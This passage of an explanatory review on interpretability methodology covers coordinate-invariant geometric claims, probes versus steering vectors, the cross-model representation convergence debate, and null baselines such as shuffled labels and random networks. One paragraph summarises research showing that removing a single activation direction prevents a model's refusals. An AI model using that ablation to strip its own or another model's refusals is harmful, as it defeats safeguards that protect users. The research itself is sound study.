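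The choice of coordinates is much more constrained in the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so any change of coordinates must be the same in the embeddings, all the layers and the output step (*ARO*, 2026). Most layers also begin by normalising the activation, commonly by dividing it by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, but the map $A$ would lengthen some activations more than others, so after the division the transformed model would no longer match the original.

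The normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned gain. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can rotate the stream without changing the model's output once these gains have been moved into the neighbouring weights. If the gains stay where they are, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). Both kinds of transformation preserve all angles and distances.

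Absolute lengths in the residual stream don't belong to the model, because doubling the embeddings and everything the layers write doubles the whole stream, and the normalisation removes the factor. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) considers scaling by a different factor at each depth, which preserves the function only if the network has an extra multiplier on the path that carries the old activation forward. Standard transformers have no such multiplier. A claim about angles in the residual stream can therefore be about the model, but the same claim about keys depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used.

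### The four parts of a geometric claim

Yao and colleagues turn these observations into a rule for stating claims. The researcher specifies a space of objects $M$, which is the kind of thing the claim is about, such as a direction, a plane or a vector with a definite length. The *equivalence group* $G$ is the set of transformations that the claim treats as mere changes of description. The procedure $F$ produces the object from the activations, and the predicate $P$ is the statement about the object that has to be true or false. If $\phi$ stands for the model's activations, the four parts fit together when

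$$F(g\cdot\phi) = g\cdot F(\phi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(g\cdot m) = P(m)$$

for every transformation $g$ in $G$ and every object $m$ in $M$. The first equation requires that transforming the activations and then running the procedure gives the same object as running the procedure and then transforming the result. The second requires that the transformation never changes whether the statement is true. In addition, $G$ has to contain every function-preserving change that the architecture allows at the place where the researcher reads the activations.

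Three groups cover most cases. Affine maps are all invertible linear maps, with or without a shift of the origin. Similarities are rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling, and isometries are the same without the rescaling. This is what survives under each, following the audit by Yao and colleagues:

| Property | Affine maps | Similarities | Isometries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (how many independent directions the activations fill) | yes | yes | yes |
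| Span (the flat region they fill) | yes | yes | yes |
| Angles and cosines between directions | no | yes | yes |
| Directions of greatest variance | no | yes | yes |
| Intrinsic dimension, as estimated from neighbour distances | no | yes | yes |
| Which points are nearest neighbours | no | yes | yes |
| Norms and distances | no | no | yes |
| Size of a steering intervention | no | no | yes |

The entry for intrinsic dimension is about the usual estimates, which rely on ratios of distances. An affine map changes those ratios but not the dimension of a smooth curve or surface.

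Researchers can always make a claim admissible by shrinking the group, as long as the architecture permits it, so Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. In the weekday example, an affine map turns the circle into an ellipse and keeps the days in calendar order. The claim that the days follow calendar order around a loop therefore holds under all affine maps, whereas the claim that they are evenly spaced on a circle holds only under similarities. But researchers often find the loop's plane by looking for the directions of greatest variance, which an affine map can change. With that procedure, even the claim about order holds only under similarities. This is not a problem in the residual stream, but in an attention head's keys, the loop could appear in one version of the model and not in another.

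The rewritten curvature claim about denied commissions passes the same check because it compares the most and least curved answers from one model, and rescaling all activations equally doesn't change their ranking. A fixed cut-off such as "curvature above 0.2" would be meaningless without a scale, since Menger curvature halves when all activations double.

### Why a probe is not a steering vector

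In the toy model of sentiment, the same direction $d$ served as a probe and as a steering vector. In code both are lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine or use one in place of the other. But they transform differently under a change of coordinates $A$, so they are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement between two activations, so it changes as activations do, from $v$ to $Av$. A probe is a set of weights for reading activations, and to keep its output the same it must change from $w$ to $(A^{-1})^\top w$.

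Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example. After the map, the steering vector is (1, 1) and the probe is still (0, 1), so the angle between them has gone from 0 to 45 degrees. The angle therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Their dot product is 1 before and after the map, so steering still raises the probe's reading by the same amount.

If someone steers the second version of the network by adding the probe's weights, (0, 1), this amounts to adding $A^{-1}$(0, 1) = (−1, 1) in the original coordinates. The probe's reading rises, but the first coordinate also falls by one, which changes whatever feature it carries. Adding the probe's weights in the first version would not have this side effect. It comes from using a probe as a displacement, but an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model entangles two features.

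Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in every coordinate system, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. A conversion therefore needs an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and the researcher has to justify the choice. Park and colleagues propose one called the "causal inner product". If the group of allowed coordinate changes contains only similarities, researchers can compare the directions of a probe and a steering vector by cosine. Using the probe's weights as a displacement of a definite size requires that the group contain only isometries.

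"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction," by Arditi and colleagues, reports two interventions based on the same vector, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this vector at its full length caused refusals, and removing everything along its direction prevented them. Both interventions worked, so the paper's result is hardly refuted, but "a single direction" completely describes only the second intervention, because the first also depends on the vector's length.

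### Do different models share one geometry?

The choice of equivalence matters most when researchers compare models. The best-known claim based on such comparisons is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when some are trained on images and others on text.

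In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score was the fraction of the ten image-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. Better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models. The highest scores were around 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the structure unexplained.

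According to Yao and colleagues, the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which representations count as equivalent. Allowing all invertible linear maps as changes of description can make it nearly trivial, but if only isometries count, it is almost certainly false, because absolute distances will differ between models with different widths and training objectives.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every pair of models the same score when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. This assumes that no activation is a linear combination of the others. For example, three activations in general position in three-dimensional space form a basis, and some invertible linear map sends them to any other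 basis. Such a measure therefore can't distinguish a trained model's activations for three sentences from three random vectors. The same holds for a thousand sentences in a thousand or more dimensions. The Wikipedia comparison was partly in this range, with up to eight times as many dimensions as samples.

Kornblith and colleagues recommended measures that are unchanged by rotations and uniform rescaling but by no other transformations. They proposed one called CKA, which compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. Nearest-neighbour agreement is also unchanged by these transformations. But measures that share this property can still test different things, because neighbour agreement depends only on which points are close, while CKA depends on how close they are.

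*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that this difference matters once the scores are corrected for chance. Wide models get a higher CKA by chance when there are few samples. Deep models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, repeat the whole search for the best match many times, and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero. If the raw score is 0.40 and the shuffled threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

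Before calibration, CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still evidence that distances converge, though weaker than before calibration.

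Other researchers then disputed almost every part of this conclusion. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among more images and captions. Agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With few candidates, two models may agree that a picture of a car is closest to the only other car. With millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the larger number of candidates can't explain the whole drop. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the dataset, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the dataset grew. The two types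 of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that switching from a neighbour-based measure to CKA changes two things at once, from local to global and from relations to distances. The study linked all the points of each model by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this global measure also rose with capability, but agreement weakened when the links' lengths also had to match.

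In the newest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join a point to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the local measure. They also found that calibration can penalise large models too much, because it subtracts the highest chance level of CKA. That level occurs in layers whose activations spread over many dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, which has only four sizes, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its sign, so it is still an open question whether models converge globally.

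They attribute much of the disagreement to some criteria being stricter than others. The original hypothesis implies that ideal models agree on all distances, but the main evidence for it was about neighbours, and two models can agree on every neighbour and still disagree about distances. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also finds that, with captions, a raw score mixes agreement about the scene with sensitivity to the caption's wording. "Different models share a representation" is therefore several hypotheses. The evidence supports the hypothesis that models share coarse neighbourhoods, but is against the hypothesis that they share fine neighbourhoods across images and text. Language models agree with one another much better. When Koepke and colleagues gave six of them long descriptions of images from the same category, the models' distances between descriptions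 had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

### The geometry of the model in hand

Training produces one set of weights, and in those weights the angle between two keys has a definite, measurable value. It may seem odd to call that angle unreal because a transformed copy of the network, which nobody trained or deploys, would have a different one.

Yao and colleagues accept the point but argue that it limits what the measurement describes. An angle that changes between equivalent versions of a network is a property of the particular weights measured and of the training that produced them. Anyone who claims more, for example that language models in general keep two features perpendicular, has to show that the angle is the same across training runs with different random seeds. Yao and colleagues add that researchers rarely do this.

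There is some reason to expect geometry to be stable across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights had similar directions of greatest variance, and therefore similar distances. They also note that training depends on the choice of coordinates, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. But Shi and colleagues showed that two runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another, almost surely end with different geometries when they start from independent random weights and use idealised gradient descent. More data doesn't prevent this, but adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the best solutions agree on all distances. Several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that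 didn't meet its assumptions, so it shows that instability is possible but not how common it is in language models.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes a suitable test. The researchers trained ten copies of each of their small GPT models from different seeds and, for each of the 45 pairs of copies, correlated the two tables of distances. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used three seeds and found that the pattern of resemblance between layers was very similar each time. That result is encouraging, but two runs could share this pattern and still have different angles between sentiment and truthfulness, so a claim about that angle needs a test that compares the angle itself across runs.

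Retraining a large model ten times is too expensive for most researchers. They can still rule out some claims without retraining by applying a function-preserving change to the weights, confirming that the outputs are the same, and measuring again. If the quantity changes, it isn't a property of the function. Numerical precision matters for this check. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, rescaling the layers should have changed nothing, but 16-bit arithmetic alone produced a drift of about 3%. If the quantity doesn't change, only new training runs can show whether it generalises, since networks can also compute the same function with geometries that no linear map relates. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as using a probe to monitor one deployed model. The direction only needs to be right in that model, and the company running it can fit a new probe when it replaces the model.

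Stability can also depend on which geometric object the researcher studies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model's activations with different random seeds. Many of the learned directions rarely reappeared with a new seed, but the subspaces they spanned did. A claim about one of these subspaces would therefore have replicated even where a claim about a single direction in it would not.

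## Working out what would be seen if the hypothesis were false

A shape can reappear in every training run and still be uninformative, because some shapes appear in almost any cloud of points with thousands of dimensions. Others come from how researchers process the data before measuring it. To recognise these cases, they need a *baseline*, the result the same measurement would give if the hypothesis were false. For claims about right angles, a few lines of algebra give a first baseline.

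### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Take two vectors of length one, $u$ and $v$, that point in random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions. Their cosine is the dot product $u \cdot v$. Rotating the whole space doesn't change it, so we can rotate until $v$ = (1, 0, …, 0), and the cosine is then just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. Since $u$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, the mean of $u_1$ is 0. To find the spread, we use the fact that $u$ has length one, so

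$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[u_2^2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[u_n^2] = 1$$

All $n$ coordinates behave alike, so each term is $1/n$, and the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In three dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.58, so random vectors meet at a wide range of angles. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has activations of 2,048 numbers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.022. A typical random pair is therefore within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Among 1,000 random pairs, the largest cosine is about 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees. Chance could easily produce an angle of 88 degrees between two concepts in this model, but a cosine of 0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero and needs an explanation.

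### A theory that predicts right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived right angles from a theory of what a concept vector should do. The theory is about the model's last step, which scores each token $y$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with the token's own vector $\gamma(y)$, called its *unembedding*. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the final activation therefore changes the gap between the scores of tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by $\ell \cdot (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$.

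A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely. But it shouldn't make "dog" gain on "sparrow", because then it would be a vector for some mixture of animal and mammal. This means that all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. From this requirement, Park and colleagues proved that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

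The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. The animal vector should also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided figure, here a triangle), with each category's words clustered at its corner.

All of this depends on the coordinates. Unembeddings are applied to activations, as probes are, so comparing a direction among unembeddings with one among activations requires an inner product. Park and colleagues use one they call the *causal inner product*, which makes two concepts perpendicular if each can be varied without changing the other, as the language of a sentence and the sex of its subject can. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give an example in conference slides on the same paper. The activation for "She is the" minus the one for "He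 is the" is a direction for sex among activations, and the unembedding of "queen" minus that of "king" is the corresponding direction among unembeddings. Under the causal inner product, the two become the same direction.

To estimate this inner product, Park and colleagues *whiten* the unembeddings:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding and then rescales the cloud to have the same variance in every direction. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud centred on the origin has a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. The model's outputs don't change if the activations undergo the matching inverse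 transformation.

The predicted right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's unembeddings without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support for whitening, reporting that sparse autoencoders found no meaningful features in unembeddings without it. But whitening tends to widen narrow angles into right angles, so it is risky to use when testing a prediction of right angles.

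### The same shapes in nonsense

An early version of the paper reported the right angles and the polytopes in Gemma-2B. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the same code on data that shouldn't have produced them. They had ChatGPT write lists of words for emotions such as joy, sadness and anger, and five "nonsense" categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. In another test, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. The right angles and the polytopes appeared each time.

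The post's six-token example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a vocabulary consists of the tokens $a$ to $f$ and that activations have six numbers. Whitening makes the six unembeddings perpendicular and equally long, and we can set their length to 1. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only $a$. If each category vector is the mean of its members, then

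$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a$$

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{3}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Subtracting one product from the other gives $\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = 0$, which is what the theory predicts for animals and mammals. (The post uses the sum $a+b+c$ without dividing by three, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so this identity fails, although the others in the post still hold.) If "nant" is the subcategory that contains only $b$, then $\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (a - b)$ = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the second prediction also holds. Subtracting the average leaves the six vectors about 102 degrees apart instead of 90, but both identities still hold.

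The right angle comes from averaging $a$ into the vector of the larger category. It appears even though the words "blegg" and "lant" mean nothing and the unembeddings could have been anything before whitening.

Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its unembedding vectors perpendicular. But if the whitened vectors were random, they would be nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between a category vector and the step to its subcategory would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.022, the same as for two random directions.

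The polytopes are even easier to explain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, the averages of any few lists of words will almost certainly be the corners of such a figure. The only result that could have failed to appear is the clustering of each list's words at its own corner, and the paper's first author, Kiho Park, wrote in a reply to the critics that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

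A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out a further problem with one of the plots at issue. It showed words in the plane of the animal and mammal vectors, with the mammal words in the corner where both values are high. The mammal words were used to calculate both vectors, so they would end up there whatever they meant.

The emotion test is weaker evidence than the other two. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, because joy and sadness are opposites, but found the values spread around zero. Park answered that their plot didn't use a vector for joy. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, ten standard deviations above zero. The theory predicts a positive cosine, because joy and sadness are both emotions and should share the emotion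 vector, as mammal and bird share the animal vector. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so it isn't obvious that their vectors should point in opposite directions.

### Better comparisons, and one that fails

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper has several. It covers 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

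In one comparison, Park and colleagues replaced each category's real parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine was then far from zero, and they took this as a sign that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* objects that the contrast is nearly automatic. Let $m$ be the mammal vector and $r$ the random parent, both of length one and nearly perpendicular. Then

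$$(m - r) \cdot r = m \cdot r - r \cdot r \approx 0 - 1 = -1$$

The length of $m - r$ is about 1.41, so the cosine is about −0.71. Any two perpendicular unit vectors give this result, including vectors for two nonsense categories. The comparison would therefore have given the same result if the critics were entirely right.

Park and colleagues made a much more informative comparison by shuffling the unembeddings among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "sandwich". When they estimated each category from all its words, the right angles remained after shuffling, for the same reason that they appear in the six-token example. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that many of the words used to estimate the mammal vector were no longer used for the animal vector. The cosines then moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled unembeddings but stayed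 close to zero with the real ones.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If category vectors are plain means of random vectors, and the subcategory contains half of the category's words, the 70% samples should give a cosine of about −0.24. The paper uses a more elaborate estimator, so the figures needn't match exactly. The real vectors behave differently because the words in a real category have something in common, so the average of 70% of them is almost the same as the average of all of them.

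In the revised paper, the researchers also tested this common component directly. They fitted each category vector to 70% of the category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto the vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that Gemma's unembeddings carry WordNet categories as vectors, and nothing in the critique contradicts it.

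Park and colleagues also report an intervention, but it adds little to this. On average, adding a plant-to-animal vector raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But in the last layer, this change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, so the experiment measures the same geometry again. The researchers also used the same words to estimate the vector and to test it. The −0.06 average has a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs of reptile and mammal words did shift.

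### A rival explanation from word counts

Shuffling can show that the geometry has to do with meaning, but not why it exists. According to Park and colleagues, the right angles arise because a model needs to change "animal" without disturbing "mammal versus bird". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler explanation, which is that related words appear near one another in text.

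They measured how strongly pairs of words co-occur, relative to what their individual frequencies would imply. The strength fell with the number of steps $d$ between the words in WordNet's tree, roughly as $\alpha e^{-\beta d}$. For a small tree of organisms, $\beta$ was 1.235, so each extra step reduced the strength to about 29% of its previous value. They then used only the fitted curve to calculate the vectors that word2vec would assign to the words. Word2vec is a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text. When they applied Park and colleagues' test to these vectors, the cosines between categories and the steps to their subcategories were again close to zero, but not when the parents were shuffled.

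We would therefore see nearly right angles even if the functional theory were false, because word2vec-style vectors have them without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy. Gemma may still use the arrangement. Nava and Wyart allow that it may be useful, and argue only that it didn't arise because it was useful.

Their account also predicts that the directions of greatest variance will separate broad categories first and narrow ones later, so that one direction divides plants from animals and the next ones divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet and compared the leading directions with the predicted ones. The two sets matched far better than they did after shuffling, in both word2vec and Gemma. In Gemma, the conclusion was similar with and without whitening, so this pattern depends less on the processing than the right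 angles do.

All of this concerns the last layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) goes further by mapping a concept's activation in an earlier layer to its category's activation in a later one, including for multi-token names such as that of the baseball player Babe Ruth. It distinguishes three kinds of evidence: recovering a category, describing its geometry, and testing whether an edit fits the wider hierarchy.

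### Choosing a baseline

The dispute over Gemma involved several kinds of baseline, and each can rule out a different explanation.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The real vectors, and the sizes and overlaps of the categories | The shape comes from high dimension, category overlap or the fitting method | The categories differ in something besides meaning, such as word frequency |
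| Random concepts | The real vectors with their real words, in arbitrary groups | Any group of words would give the shape | The same, unless the random groups resemble the real ones |
| Matched covariance | The average and the covariance of the real vectors | A few directions with large variance are enough to give the shape | The vectors have clusters or curves unrelated to the hypothesis |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input text | The shape comes from the network's design or from the text | Training produced the shape for some other reason |

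Shuffling works only if it preserves everything the hypothesis isn't about. In the Gemma study, the right angles remained when the shuffle kept the overlaps between categories. If Park and colleagues had instead drawn new, unrelated word lists for parent and child, the right angles would have disappeared, and the real result would have looked much better than it was. Researchers also have to repeat any search for the best layer after each shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues did in their calibration.

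Choosing random concepts is harder than it seems. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the critics' earlier post, suspected that ChatGPT's nonsense lists weren't random enough. Most of the words name concrete things, so they share a component of meaning. The reader instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The polytopes still appeared, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, and the right angles looked less crisp. The size of a polytope may therefore carry information that its existence does not. A stricter test could match each random list to a real category in word frequency, part of speech and capitalisation.

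A matched-covariance baseline replaces the assumption behind the figure of 0.022, that all directions are equally likely. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variances along the main directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, and the cloud is centred on the origin, the cosine of two random points from it has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}$$

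With equal variances, this reduces to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If 10 of the 2,048 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, the standard deviation rises to about 0.1, as if the space had an effective dimension of only 90. A cosine of 0.2 is then about two standard deviations from zero, rather than the nine given by the simple formula. Accounting for unequal variances can therefore make an apparent discovery unremarkable, or a true right angle more surprising than it seemed.

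Researchers can build this baseline by drawing artificial points from a Gaussian with the same average and covariance as the real activations, then running the whole analysis on them. Shuffling labels over the whole set, as Nava and Wyart did with the words of each tree, also preserves the covariance. But the Gaussian version removes clusters and curves as well, so it is better for testing claims about the shape of the cloud as a whole. As with other null hypotheses, rejecting this one only weakly supports any particular shape.

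### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had deliberately not corrected for testing a very large number of spots, to show what happens without that correction. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same kind of problem, because its methods often give plausible results on networks with random weights.

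Their own example uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. They fed it 300 film reviews and averaged the activations over each review's tokens. Several of the main directions of variance correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews better than chance. The probe's success is probably a real effect, because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so reviews that contain "wonderful" end up in a different region from those that contain "dreadful". But it doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment.

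Méloux and colleagues propose a test against such networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

They tried this on probes for the trained BERT, with 20 random copies. For sentiment, every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers were starting to do better than the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails at the 5% level if even one copy happens to match or beat it. The sentiment result shows that the random copies do surprisingly well, but it doesn't show that the trained layers add nothing.

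Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. According to Méloux and colleagues, Heap and others found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers also recover components that look interpretable. A likely explanation is that researchers usually judge a component by reading the texts that activate it most. If a random network gives the word "toaster" its own vector, the autoencoder can learn a component for that vector, and the texts that activate it most will all mention toasters. A convincing list of examples is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the concept. It would be more informative to look for components that autoencoders find in the trained network but not in random copies, such as components that respond to one idea in many different wordings.

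The same review reports false positives from methods that intervene on the network. Searches for circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task, have produced several incompatible explanations even for random networks. Methods that change activations therefore need a baseline, just as methods that only read them do.

### When an untrained network is the wrong baseline

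Some claims aren't about training. A company that just wants to monitor the sentiment of the text its model processes needs only the formation claim to be true. If that claim were also true of a random network, the company's probe would be no less accurate. Such a result would count only against the further claim that the model *learned* to represent sentiment.

A probe can even work better on a random network than on the trained one, and this would not refute the hypothesis being tested. The random network's layers scramble the input but may preserve most of the differences between texts, whereas training can remove differences that don't help to predict the next word. If a probe for the exact third word of a sentence works better on the random network, the trained model may still represent that word, and may even use it, in a form that is somewhat harder to read.

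Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. Méloux and colleagues tested the claim that language models represent the locations of places on a map, using Pythia-160M, a small model made for research. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, because a place name's embedding already contains some information about where the place is. By the final layers, the trained model did significantly better than the random copies, so its layers must have added something. If they had also randomised the embeddings, part of the difference would have come from the embeddings, and they could have wrongly attributed that part to the layers.

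For most detailed hypotheses, though, an untrained network is too easy to beat. Méloux and colleagues themselves call it "a very low bar". Random unembeddings are unrelated to the meanings of words, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would pass the test. For animals and mammals, the harder baseline is the set of vectors that Nava and Wyart built from word counts. The functional theory implies exact right angles in the ideal case, while the angles between the count-based vectors are slightly off 90 degrees even without noise. If Gemma's angles were reliably closer to 90 degrees than the word counts imply, that would be evidence for the functional theory that neither shuffled labels nor random weights could provide.

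## Measuring shape, dimension and similarity from a finite sample

Gemma's angles and the angles that word counts imply are both estimates, so a comparison between them is only as reliable as the measurements. A model can process any text, but researchers compute a shape, a dimension or a similarity score from its activations on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Some of the typical errors in these computations look exactly like the patterns that geometric hypotheses predict.

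### Why ordered data form an arch

Many pictures of activations come from *principal component analysis* (PCA). It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Plotting the first two components reduces thousands of dimensions to two. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so very different clouds of points can give the same result. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show a bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several such clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same principal components.

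PCA and similar methods tend to plot ordered data as an arch, even if the order is a plain sequence with two ends. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, although a model that only lines the members up from left to right is enough to produce such a curve.

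The bend appears because distances level off as items get further apart in the sequence. Suppose that A, M and Z are the start, middle and end of a sequence, and that no two items can be more than 1 apart. If A and M are 1 apart, and so are M and Z, a straight line would need A and Z to be 2 apart. They are only 1 apart, so the three items form a triangle. Distances between activations can level off in the same way, because vectors for unrelated inputs are often nearly perpendicular and don't get much further apart than that. An arch is therefore good evidence that neighbours in the sequence are similar, but we can infer little from it about why the model would bend the sequence.

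Even noise gives smooth curves if it accumulates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied PCA to random walks, which are paths that take every step in a new random direction. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the position on component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

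$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and this component carries a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component therefore has 61% and the second 15%. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the plot shows a parabola. The actual path is jagged, with nearly a right angle at every step.

If the residual stream updates of a 32-layer model were unrelated random vectors in four thousand dimensions, a PCA plot of the path through the layers would still show a smooth arch and capture about three quarters of the variance. Before taking such a plot as evidence that reasoning follows a curve, researchers should run the same analysis on random walks with the same step lengths.

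Small shifts in time can also create components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all give the same response $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a slightly different delay, so that cell $i$ is shifted by $\tau_i$. Then

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

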